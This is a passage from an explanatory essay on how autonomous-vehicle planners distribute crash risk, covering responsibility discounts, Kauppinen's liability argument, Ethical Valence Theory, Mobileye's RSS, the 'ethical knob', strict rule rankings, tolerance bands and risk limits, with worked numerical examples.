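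Tolksdorf and colleagues ran each of their 683 scenarios seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two. The three runs assumed that other road users could predict the AV's movements well, moderately or badly. The collective planner's total risk was equal to or lower than the egoistic planner's at every level of predictability, and the difference was largest when others could predict the AV well. The collective planner took on a small extra risk itself, which the researchers compare to human drivers accepting some risk for the benefit of others.

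The AV's behaviour depended a good deal on how predictable it was to other drivers. In one merging scene, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap under the assumption that other drivers could predict it well. Otherwise it slowed down and waited for a larger gap. An altruistic AV could also be less cautious than an egoistic one. In the merging scenes with good predictability, it travelled about 8 percent further, and its average distance to the nearest car was 7.8 metres, compared with 9.3 metres for the egoistic AV.

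The results are better evidence about uncertainty than about injury. The researchers measured severity by kinetic energy, and they expect a fuller model to show larger differences between the parties. T-junctions made up 547 of the scenarios, so they dominate the totals. The researchers also judged the planners by the same kind of risk estimate that the planners minimised, and did not report injuries.

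It is also debatable whether a measure of a nearby road user's danger should include their uncertainty about what the AV will do. If a cyclist can see the AV clearly, the planner treats the cyclist's risk as lower and may pass closer. That makes sense if the cyclist can use what they see to move out of the way. But the simulated road users never reacted to the AV, so predicting it well could not have helped them avoid a crash.

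## Responsibility for the danger and the claims of passengers

The Bayes, equality and maximin principles count a pedestrian's risk in full, whether the pedestrian is crossing on a green light or has run out against a red one. This can seem unfair to anyone the car might hit instead. Some proposals therefore give less weight to a person's risk if they created the danger, and others give special weight to the AV's passengers.

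### A discount for creating the danger

The Munich planner has a term for this, which Geisslinger and colleagues call the responsibility principle. Each road user *i* gets a number *r* for how far they are responsible for the danger, and the planner subtracts that share of their risk:

$$J_R=\sum_i r_i R_i,\quad 0\le r_i<1\qquad\qquad J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

With a discount of 0.2, 80 percent of the person's risk still counts in the Bayes term. Geisslinger and colleagues keep *r* below 1 because, at 1, the term would leave out the person's risk. They subtract the discount with the same weight as the Bayes term so that the AV never gains by endangering a responsible person for no benefit.

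The printed formulas don't quite achieve this. The Bayes term divides the total risk by the number of road users, *n*, but the discount, *r*, is not divided by *n*, so each person's risk has a weight of 1/*n* − *r*. With four road users and a discount of 0.5, the weight is −0.25, and a trajectory would score better the more it endangered that person. Dividing the discount by *n* as well fixes this, and the calculations below assume this correction.

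The planner can discount the risk to a road user on three grounds, one of which is a breach of traffic rules. For each moment, it works out the road user's "reachable set", the area they could physically and lawfully reach. If a possible collision with a pedestrian lies outside the pedestrian's reachable set, the pedestrian counts as responsible for it. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the discount to future research, but say it should depend on the kind and severity of the violation.

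A road user's protection can also be discounted for the danger their vehicle brings to the road through its mass and speed. Every motorised road user would then get slightly less protection, however well they drive, because few people would die on the roads without motor vehicles. This partly answers the worry that the owner of a heavy car gains safety by putting others at more risk. But a discount based on the vehicle's total mass works badly for buses. It would give 40 passengers in a 12-tonne bus less protection than the lone driver of a 1,500 kg car, although the bus brings 300 kg per person to the road and the car brings five times as much.

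The remaining basis for assigning responsibility is the options each party had. In a rear-end collision, the driver behind could have kept a longer gap, while the driver in front could have done little. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) presents a related measure of responsibility, based on how much one road user's movement reduces the actions available to another.

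Geisslinger and colleagues left the discount out of their 2,000 simulated scenarios, so the simulation offers no evidence about whom the discount would protect. One of their reasons for including the discount is to discourage people from stepping in front of AVs that they know will stop, but the simulation can't show whether it would have that effect.

### A pedestrian crossing against a red light

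Suppose a pedestrian steps out against a red light, too close for the AV to stop. If the AV brakes in its lane, it has a 2 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian, with a harm of 0.5. If it also steers right, it misses the pedestrian but has a 1 percent chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm of 0.6. These figures are invented, and the table leaves out the equality and maximin terms.

| Discount for the pedestrian | Counted risk if the AV stays in its lane | Counted risk if it steers right | Choice |
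|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.006 | Steer right |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.006 | Steer right |
| 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.006 | Stay in lane |

The choice changes when

$$r > 1-\frac{R_{\text{cyclist}}}{R_{\text{pedestrian}}} = 1-\frac{0.006}{0.010}=0.4$$

A discount of 0.2 is close to a tie-breaker, since the vehicle protects the cyclist only if the pedestrian's risk is less than 1.25 times the cyclist's. With a discount of 0.8, the vehicle protects the cyclist unless the pedestrian's risk is at least five times the cyclist's. In a thousand emergencies like this one, the larger discount would lead to ten serious injuries to pedestrians instead of six to cyclists.

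The discount would also affect cases with no cyclist. The planner weighs risk against delay, so a discount of 0.8 makes the pedestrian's safety count for a fifth as much against the passenger's time. If the planner valued a statistical life at $14.2 million, it would in effect use $2.8 million for this pedestrian. Someone could accept that a careless pedestrian should bear more of an unavoidable risk without accepting that the AV should slow down less for them. The planner ignores delay in emergencies where no trajectory meets its normal limits, but the problem remains in milder cases. A designer could avoid it by applying the discount only when comparing one person's risk with another's.

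The equality term still counts everyone's risk in full, so a discount makes levelling down more likely. If the safest person has a discount of 0.8, levelling down can happen once the equality weight is more than a tenth of the Bayes weight, compared with half when there is no discount. With a discount above about 0.55, even the survey weights in Geisslinger's thesis would allow it.

### Kauppinen's argument

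In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen (2020) makes the philosophical case for counting responsibility, starting from the ethics of self-defence. A person who voluntarily creates a danger can become "liable" to harm, meaning they lose their right not to suffer it, though they don't necessarily deserve it.

In one of Kauppinen's cases, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver can't stop in time and must either hit them or turn onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks the driver must not turn, because Sven should not suffer for the students' fun. In a second case, three marathon runners have followed misleading signs onto an open road. They have every reason to believe the road is closed to traffic, so they are no more liable than the one person on the footpath,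 and the driver should turn to reduce the number of people at risk.

Kauppinen holds a person at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation if they meet three conditions:

1. They were in a position to know that their action might create such a situation.
2. They could have done something else without unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
3. They acted voluntarily.

The marathon runners fail the first condition, and the students would fail the second if they had been running from a terrorist attack. When a liable person and an innocent person are both at risk, the driver should normally direct the risk towards the liable person, ideally in proportion to their responsibility. This duty comes before minimising harm, although Kauppinen allows exceptions, for example to prevent a catastrophe.

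The Munich discount gives the same result as Kauppinen's rule for the students only if it is large enough. If everyone faces the same risk, three students with a discount of 0.8 count as 0.6 of a person, so the planner protects Sven. With a discount of 0.2, they count as 2.4 people, so the planner turns towards him. Even at 0.8, it would turn towards him if there were six students. Kauppinen's rule has no such fixed number, and it doesn't specify how many deaths would be a catastrophe.

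More controversially, Kauppinen argues that an AV's user is liable too. Jerry maintains his car carefully, but a freak failure sends it towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can hit Janey or drive into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry is slightly liable because he chose to use a heavy, fast machine and should have known it might endanger somebody. Janey is not liable, since sunbathing creates no significant danger to others. A human driver in Jerry's position might be allowed to favour their own life. But the programmer is a third party with no special duty to Jerry, and so should by default direct more of the risk towards him.

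Jerry's liability is small, but if only one person can be hit, even a small difference in liability would send him into the ravine every time. Kauppinen suggests a weighted lottery, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering Jerry and a one-fifth chance of endangering Janey. This better reflects the small difference between them, although Janey would sometimes be endangered despite having done nothing to become liable.

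Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue that an AV's user is not to blame for a crash, since the user did the same as other users and was unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck excuses the user from blame but not from liability, which depends on who should fairly bear the consequences of the user's choice. Ordinary opinion may support Kauppinen. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of responsibility for accidents involving fully automated cars, ran seven experiments with 2,668 people. It compared the owner of a driverless car, a robotaxi passenger and the passenger of an ordinary taxi, none of whom controlled the vehicle. Contrary to the usual ethical and legal view, participants held the occupants of driverless cars responsible to some degree.

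Kauppinen's argument is more convincing for a lone adult on a leisure trip than for AV passengers in general. Someone taking a heart attack patient to hospital has a full excuse, and a person who can't walk far may have no reasonable alternative to the car. A child in the back seat didn't choose to travel, and driving the car into a ravine would endanger the child as well as the parents.

### Careless pedestrians, frightened pedestrians and children

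A camera may show that a pedestrian crossed on red, but not why. Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at judging recklessness from subtle cues, but doubted that near-future AVs could do the same. This could be a reason to restrict AVs in places with many pedestrians, or to have human drivers take over there. Kauppinen accepts that either measure would probably cause more accidents overall, and that saving enough lives might justify some injustice in rare cases.

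Geisslinger and colleagues concede that an autonomous vehicle may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. They reply that an algorithm can use only limited information, and that occasional errors are no reason to leave ethics out of the software. This is a good defence of trying to estimate risk. It is a weaker defence of giving less weight to the risk faced by people responsible for the danger, because a planner without that discount would not make this particular error.

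A planner could reduce the error by multiplying the discount by the probability that the person was responsible. In the red-light example, a discount of 0.8 would then change the AV's choice only if that probability was above 50 percent. Some innocent people would still lose protection, and nobody knows how accurate such a probability would be.

Children are a harder case. A six-year-old who chases a ball into the road breaks the same rule as an adult but cannot understand the danger, so under Kauppinen's conditions the child is not liable. To exempt children, the AV would have to estimate age, and it would sometimes mistake a short adult for a child or a tall child for an adult. Germany's ethics commission also opposed distinguishing between potential victims by age, though it is debatable whether this should rule out an exemption that only spares children a disadvantage.

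The discount also resembles a penalty, especially if it grows with the severity of the violation. Kauppinen can fairly answer that liability is about sharing unavoidable harm, not about what anyone deserves. But the size of the risk has little to do with the offence. In the example, crossing on red leads to a 1 percent chance of serious injury if a cyclist is beside the car and to none if there is room to steer around the pedestrian, and no court would set a penalty that way. A small discount that breaks near-ties is much easier to defend than one that makes the AV impose five times as much risk on a person whose reasons it can't detect.

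### Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) bases priority mainly on who and where people are, and much less on fault. In its Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a "valence", a rank for how important society considers it to protect people like them. A "moral profile" then determines how the AV weighs its passengers' claims against everyone else's.

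Passengers have a special claim because they expect the car to act on their behalf, much as they would themselves if they were driving. Evans and colleagues consider some partiality admirable, and worry that people would not accept a car that never showed any. But the passengers' claim is only one consideration, and it doesn't entitle them to protection regardless of the harm to others.

The theory applies only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. In an example, Evans and colleagues rank young pedestrians highest, then old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. They then compare two profiles:

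- Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the AV's passengers at severe risk.
- Threshold egoism protects the AV's passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

"Severe" means roughly a 10 percent chance of serious injury. The limit for a frontal crash is a Δv of 28 km/h, and the limit for a pedestrian is 25 km/h.

In the simulated case, an AV carrying a child and two adults must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall.

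| AV's speed | Δv with the car | Δv with the pedestrian | Δv with the wall | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 83 km/h | 51 km/h | 51 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | 54 km/h | 20 km/h | 22 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 27 km/h, the altruistic car protects the pedestrian, a child, and the egoistic car protects its own passengers. At 54 km/h, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so the altruistic car puts them first and runs over the pedestrian. The egoistic car hits the wall because it can't protect its passengers without severely endangering someone with a higher valence. The altruistic profile thus stops protecting the pedestrian at the speeds where pedestrians most need protection. If Δv rises steadily between the two speeds, the switch comes at about 33 km/h, and a tiny change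 in speed around that point would determine whether the AV hits the wall or the child.

A designer could soften this with a gradual trade-off, but would then face the problem of choosing weights again. The ranking by age also conflicts with the German commission's position, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the work as a "what if" study and recommend neither profile. A valence can also resemble a penalty. In an example they take from Goodall, an AV that spares a motorcyclist with a helmet and hits one without may appear to "punish" the person who broke the rule.

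### Rules for staying blameless

Mobileye uses responsibility to decide what the AV itself must do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. It turns five rules into formulas:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
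3. Don't insist on right of way, since other people have to give it.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe distance from the car in front:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

*v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula covers the worst reasonable case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at *b*<sub>max</sub> while the rear car accelerates at *a* for its response time ρ and then brakes at *b*<sub>min</sub>. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again. A rear car that follows this rule will never hit the front one, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the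 argument to other situations and conclude that there would be no accidents if everyone kept to the rules and assumptions.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the front car might brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 23 metres. If the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², 19 metres is enough, and if it could stop instantly, the rear car would need 35 metres. If *b*<sub>max</sub> were set at 6 m/s², an AV that kept a 19-metre gap could hit a car that braked at 8 m/s² and still not be to blame under RSS. The choice of *b*<sub>max</sub> determines how much risk the people in front must accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such parameters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligation and permission,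 also treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one.

Mobileye also has a commercial reason to define blame. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that suppliers and manufacturers need a clear model of fault because they, not the passengers, are liable after a crash. RSS is still part of Mobileye's technology, and the company's *AV Safety* page reports that in May 2026 the testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for cars that need no human driver within set conditions.

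RSS doesn't rank people or give a careless pedestrian less protection. Its fifth rule requires the AV to avoid someone who has crossed on red if it can do so without causing another accident, whoever is at fault. This is attractive, and it covers most encounters with careless people. But the rule gives no answer in the red-light example, where steering away from the pedestrian endangers the cyclist. RSS also doesn't choose among blameless trajectories, so an AV could satisfy it and still pass a cyclist closer than necessary to save a few seconds.

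### What passengers are owed

A taxi or bus company has duties to its passengers that it doesn't have to strangers, because it takes their money and controls the journey. It must maintain the vehicle and drive carefully, but these duties don't entitle it to shift danger onto other people. A bus driver may not mount a crowded pavement to spare the passengers a collision. A robotaxi company could fulfil these duties and still give its passengers' risk the same weight as anyone else's.

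Consent, however, is a reason to favour pedestrians, since somebody who buys or boards an AV accepts some risk in return for the journey, while a pedestrian accepts none for the passenger's benefit. But a passenger who agrees to the ordinary risks of travel hasn't necessarily agreed to a car that would sacrifice them. Kauppinen replies that passengers only have to accept a tiny chance of dying in a rare accident, which is much less demanding than accepting near-certain death at the moment of the crash. This reply is reasonable if the company tells passengers the policy before they travel.

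Companies may not choose such a policy voluntarily. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that firms would be unlikely to comply with ethical limits on distributing risk if these reduced their profits, because firms normally try to satisfy customers, many of whom want a car that puts them first.

### Letting owners choose

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger decide. Their imagined control has an altruistic setting that favours people outside the vehicle, an impartial setting, and an egoistic setting that favours the passenger. A continuous version gives the passenger's life a weight *x* and an outsider's life a weight 1 − *x*, and the AV multiplies each weight by the chance of death.

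Suppose swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and continuing has a 70 percent chance of killing someone outside. A car that values both lives equally swerves. At *x* = 0.6, the weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for continuing, so the car continues. An outsider's life then counts for two thirds of the passenger's, the same effect as a one-third responsibility discount for everyone outside, whatever they did. At *x* = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10 percent chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and leave it to each legal system to limit how far a setting can favour the passenger.

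Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on grounds of responsibility. The law may excuse a driver who saves their own life at a stranger's expense, because the driver acted out of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice in advance is in no danger, and may not have this excuse. If the passenger sets the knob, the excuse might apply again, though the passenger might still have to pay compensation and higher insurance premiums. They also argue that people might refuse to use AVs with a compulsory impartial setting. They cite Millar's related view that designers should leave such moral choices to users where they reasonably can.

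Gogoll and Müller argue for a mandatory setting that minimises harm, because letting individuals choose would create a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each forced choice is between one passenger and two people outside, and everyone is outside the car in twice as many of these emergencies as they are inside it. For every emergency a person faces as a passenger, the expected number of times they are killed is as follows.

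| Your setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 1 | 3 |
| Egoistic | 0 | 2 |

You are safer with the egoistic setting whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is twice as high as if everyone had chosen the impartial one. This is a strong argument against free choice, provided that egoistic settings kill more people than they save and that people regularly switch between riding in cars and being outside them. A person who never travels by car has even more reason to want a mandatory setting, since they would bear the risk of other people's choices without being able to choose a setting themselves.

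Kauppinen would let users set the knob to sacrifice themselves but not to guarantee their own survival at a stranger's expense, though most buyers would probably want the second option. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have neither personal nor mandatory ethics settings. Such a car would not deliberately choose between lives in a crash, but it would still need a cost function to decide how much room to leave a cyclist.

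## Priority orders and risk limits instead of weights

When a cost function sets an exchange rate between time and risk, a large enough saving in time can outweigh some added risk to a cyclist. Some designers think certain duties shouldn't be traded off this way. They forbid some outcomes, rank the goals strictly or cap the risk, hoping to avoid setting a rate.

### Duties as constraints and traffic laws as costs

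*Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) matches two control engineering tools with two kinds of moral theory. A cost function weighs every goal against the others, so it resembles consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. A constraint resembles duty-based ethics because every trajectory must meet it. If avoiding collisions is a constraint, the AV swerves as sharply as it has to, regardless of comfort. Gerdes and Thornton saw little point in giving a collision a million times the weight of a turn of the steering wheel when avoiding the collision so clearly comes first. Extremely unequal weights can also destabilise the calculation and make the steering erratic.

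Gerdes and Thornton proposed three constraints in order of priority. An AV should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless it would otherwise hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit any other object, unless it would otherwise break one of the first two rules. To follow these rules, the AV has to recognise types of object but doesn't have to predict injuries. Because the rules ignore severity, an AV would have to choose a head-on crash at 60 km/h over brushing a pedestrian's elbow at walking pace. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the rules can produce a worse overall outcome, and suggest that society might tolerate this in very rare crashes in return for clarity. But their own example, a minor injury weighed against expensive property damage, is much easier to accept than the head-on crash.

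They penalized breaking traffic laws rather than forbidding it, because human drivers roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked car. In a simulation, an obstacle blocked the AV's lane. When the lane boundaries were hard constraints, the AV stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there, so the two blocked the road for everyone behind. When crossing a boundary only carried a penalty, the AV passed on the left or used the shoulder, depending on which had the lower penalty. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) tested such designs with a real car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

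Sometimes no trajectory meets every constraint. The usual solution is to make the constraints "soft", so the software meets them when it can and incurs a large penalty when it can't. The software then ranks the duties by the size of their penalties, which means the method still relies on weights when duties conflict.

### Ranking road users

A lexicographic order ranks goals strictly, so a lower goal matters only when the options tie on every higher one. Dictionaries order words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Hong Wang and colleagues used the idea in an AV controller. According to Li and Okhrin, the controller ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order, starting with the highest-ranked.

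The standard method solves one problem after another. *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023) sets it out in a form that, applied to risk, becomes

$$\text{for } j=1,\dots,m:\qquad \min_{\tau}\,R_j(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_i(\tau)\le R_i^{*}\ \text{ for every } i<j$$

Here τ is a trajectory, *R*<sub>j</sub> is the risk to the road user with rank *j*, and *R*<sub>i</sub>* is the lowest risk the planner found for rank *i*. If a cyclist ranks first and the AV's passenger second, the planner finds the lowest possible risk to the cyclist. It then keeps only the trajectories that achieve this and picks the one with the lowest risk to the passenger.

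This method still requires someone to decide who ranks first, but not how many seconds a collision is worth. It would have prevented the mistakes in reward functions that let a fraction of a second of driving offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues ranked rules instead of people. They worked at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, and used this system in its cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a trajectory breaks it, such as the time spent above the speed limit or the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook puts the rules in a partial order, so engineers can leave some pairs unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

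Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane. The AV can wait behind it, squeeze past without leaving the lane, or cross the line to give it more room. The top rule is to get past, and the bottom rule is to take a short path. The rules to keep clear of obstacles and to stay in the lane come between them, with neither ranked above the other. Waiting comes last because it breaks the top rule, but the other two options are incomparable because each breaks a different middle rule. A developer has to rank those two rules before the AV can drive. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings on the planning software for a test car. The planned path crossed the line when clearance ranked first and stayed in the lane when lane keeping did.

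A partial order lets a regulator set the rankings it cares about and leave the rest to the manufacturer. Censi and colleagues thought that national or global regulations should set the important safety and liability priorities after public discussion. They considered every ranking open to debate except human safety at the top. Their cars used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

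In another of their tests, an AV travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly detected two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. Its braking was limited to 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the AV swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two and made avoiding collisions that would be the AV's fault a higher priority than avoiding those that others cause. The AV then stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

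The second rulebook thus produced the faster crash. The difference in speed may have been small here, but the ranking does not limit how large it can be. A strict priority for avoiding blame works like a responsibility discount as close to 1 as possible. The AV would allow a much worse injury to a person at fault to avoid a scratch for which it was to blame.

### The last trace of risk

The same problem affects any strict ranking. Suppose an AV is already passing a cyclist when an oncoming car appears, and the AV can take one of three paths. The ranking puts the cyclist first. The risks are invented and given in millionths.

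| | Risk to the cyclist | Combined risk from a head-on crash |
|---|---|---|
| A: close to the cyclist | 0.100 | 1 |
| B: a little further out | 0.020 | 5 |
| C: far out | 0.001 | 400 |

The planner chooses C, which lowers the cyclist's risk by 0.019 millionths compared with B but raises the risk to the people in the two cars by 395 millionths, about 21,000 times as much. It would still choose C if the head-on risk were 400,000 millionths, because it uses the second column only to break ties in the first. Calculated risks with many decimal places almost never tie, so the cyclist's priority leaves everyone else with almost no protection.

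The problem is worse when safety as a whole ranks above progress. Almost every movement adds some risk to somebody, so an AV that strictly puts safety first would stay parked.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about rules in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. A trajectory with costs of 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the lower-priority one ranks above a trajectory with costs of 3.006 and 2, although the difference on the higher-priority rule is negligible.

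### Tolerances, bands and tiers

One repair is to treat small differences as ties. The planner finds the lowest possible risk to the cyclist, keeps every trajectory within a tolerance ε of it, and picks from these the one with the lowest head-on risk:

$$R_{\text{cyclist}}(\tau)\le R^{*}_{\text{cyclist}}+\varepsilon$$

In the example, a tolerance of 0.09 millionths keeps B and C, so the AV takes B. A tolerance of 0.1 millionths also keeps A, and the AV takes A. The choice of tolerance therefore has ethical consequences, and a tolerance is cruder than a weight. Within the tolerance, the ranking reverses, and the AV will add up to 0.1 millionths to the cyclist's risk for any reduction in the head-on risk, however small.

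Tolerances can also make a choice depend on an option the AV rejects. Suppose the tolerance is 0.09 and a parked van makes C impossible. The lowest available risk to the cyclist rises from 0.001 to 0.020, which brings A within the tolerance. The AV then switches from B to A, even though neither option has changed.

Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into fixed bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall in the same band, and exceeding it by 10 km/h in a worse one. Trajectories in the same band tie, and the next rule decides between them. But somebody has to choose the edges of the bands, and the method treats nearly identical risks on either side of an edge as different and quite different risks within one band as the same.

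Strict rankings of continuous quantities generally can't be written as a single score, but rankings of bands can. In one of Halder and colleagues' examples, an AV comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding a collision ranks first, progress second and staying in the lane third. The score is

$$s = 32\,b_{\text{collision}} + 4\,b_{\text{progress}} + b_{\text{lane}}$$

where each *b* is the number of the band, and 0 means no violation. Passing the vehicle and returning promptly to the lane scores 5, and staying in the lane behind it scores 20. The worst possible marks for progress and lane keeping add up to 27, so no combination of them can outweigh a collision. This is a strict priority order, but it is also a weighted sum, with weights large enough that the lower goals can never catch up. Collisions have only one band above zero in this example, so a scrape and a fatal crash both add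 32 points.

Adding more bands separates such cases. In tests on 10,000 random problems, Halder and colleagues found that finer bands brought the results closer to those of the strict ranking. Finer bands therefore also bring back the strict ranking's sensitivity to tiny differences, and someone has to decide how many bands to use.

Another repair is to put several rules on the same rank. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge equally ranked rules into one, for instance by adding them together:

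$$r = r_1 + c\,r_2$$

The constant *c* is an exchange rate. In one test, an AV had to change lanes around a stationary vehicle near a junction, and the choice of *c* determined its path. Grouping the cyclist's risk with the head-on risk would also solve the problem in the table, but someone would first have to choose how much each risk counts.

Engineers also use weights because strict rankings take too long to compute. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) describe a controller they built at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics that makes a new plan ten times a second. They solve a single problem with four tiers, for safety, traffic rules, comfort and efficiency, because solving a separate problem for every rank would be slow. The penalties in each tier are far larger than those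 in the tier below. They state that this only biases the result toward the higher tiers, and that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a violation in a higher one.

Other details of the design matter ethically. The penalty rises with the square of the violation, so a very small violation of a safety rule incurs almost none. All the rules in a tier share one penalty at each moment, set by the worst violation among them. If the truck has to come too close to one person, coming equally close to a second at the same moment adds no further penalty. Like Leben's version of maximin, the controller can therefore ignore how many people are in danger.

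In 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller kept the safety and traffic rules almost as well as the human drivers had, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. It did worse on some individual rules, including the speed limit, where its compliance was 2.3 points lower. This is decent evidence that tiers work well enough in ordinary traffic, but weak evidence about the ranking, which matters most when rules conflict badly.

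### A maximum acceptable risk

A designer can limit the risk instead of ranking goals. Geisslinger and colleagues call the limit in their Munich planner the maximum acceptable risk. In their example, an AV stays behind a cyclist because overtaking would exceed the limit.

Suppose overtaking carries a risk of 4 millionths to the cyclist and staying behind carries a risk of 1 millionth. With a limit of 5 millionths, both are allowed, and the planner chooses between them using its weights on risk and delay. With a limit of 3, the AV stays behind, even if the delay is an hour. With a limit of 0.5, neither is allowed, so the planner drops comfort and progress from its cost function and minimises risk alone until an acceptable trajectory is available.

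A limit therefore replaces the exchange rate only for trajectories that exceed it. Below the limit, the AV still needs weights to decide whether saving ten seconds is worth an added risk of 2 millionths. The limit is most useful as a safeguard against badly chosen weights, because an AV with a safer option cannot exceed it, however much time that would save.

If the limit is too low, every useful movement exceeds it. The lowest-risk option is then usually to slow down or stop, and the AV may never find an acceptable way to start again. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit from behind. If even stopping exceeds the limit, the limit can't separate good options from bad ones.

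The scope of the limit matters as much as its size. The Munich planner combines the risks from all possible collisions only for the AV itself. If the limit is 0.001 and three nearby road users each pose a risk of 0.0004 to the AV, the combined risk is about 0.0012 and the trajectory fails. A trajectory that puts three cyclists at a risk of 0.0009 each would pass, although their risks add up to 0.0027. The limit also covers only one plan of a few seconds, so a cyclist whom fifty AVs overtake on the way to work could face fifty times the limit without any single AV exceeding it.

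Geisslinger and colleagues think the limit concerns all road users, and want a public debate about how much risk society should accept for mobility. If carmakers set the limit, buyers who are in a hurry would have more influence than the cyclists they overtake. Speed limits and minimum following distances already imply some acceptable level of risk. The safety of human drivers could be a starting point, although Geisslinger and colleagues expect the public to demand that AVs be much safer.

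However, it's hard to turn an overall safety target into a limit for a single manoeuvre. Suppose human drivers seriously injured someone once in every 100 million manoeuvres. A fleet could match that average with a risk limit of one in a million per manoeuvre, if it came close to the limit only once in every hundred manoeuvres and the rest were almost free of risk. On a difficult route where every manoeuvre came close to the limit, the same limit would allow 100 times as many injuries.

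### How a limit becomes a price

Reinforcement learning can also use a limit. In the constrained form, which Li and Okhrin use in their EthicAR system, training looks for the policy π with the most reward *J* among those whose expected total risk *D* stays within a limit η:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad D(\pi)\le\eta$$

A common way to solve this introduces a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

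$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[\,J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\,\big]$$

Training adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ together. λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit, which increases the penalty for risk, and falls when the policy is safer than the limit requires. The final λ is a trade-off rate between reward and risk, equal to the reward the AV would gain if the limit were relaxed by one unit.

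Suppose engineers can set how assertively a fleet drives with a single number, *x*. In this invented example, the fleet saves 120,000*x* hours and causes *x*² serious injuries over a million trips. If one injury counts as much as λ hours, the best *x* maximises 120,000*x* − λ*x*², which gives *x* = 60,000/λ.

| Limit on serious injuries | *x* | Hours saved | Price of one injury |
|---|---|---|---|
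| 4 | 2 | 240,000 | 30,000 hours |
| 1 | 1 | 120,000 | 60,000 hours |

If an hour is worth $20, the looser limit implies a value of $600,000 for a serious injury, and the stricter one implies $1.2 million. A designer who used either value as a weight would get the same driving as with the corresponding limit.

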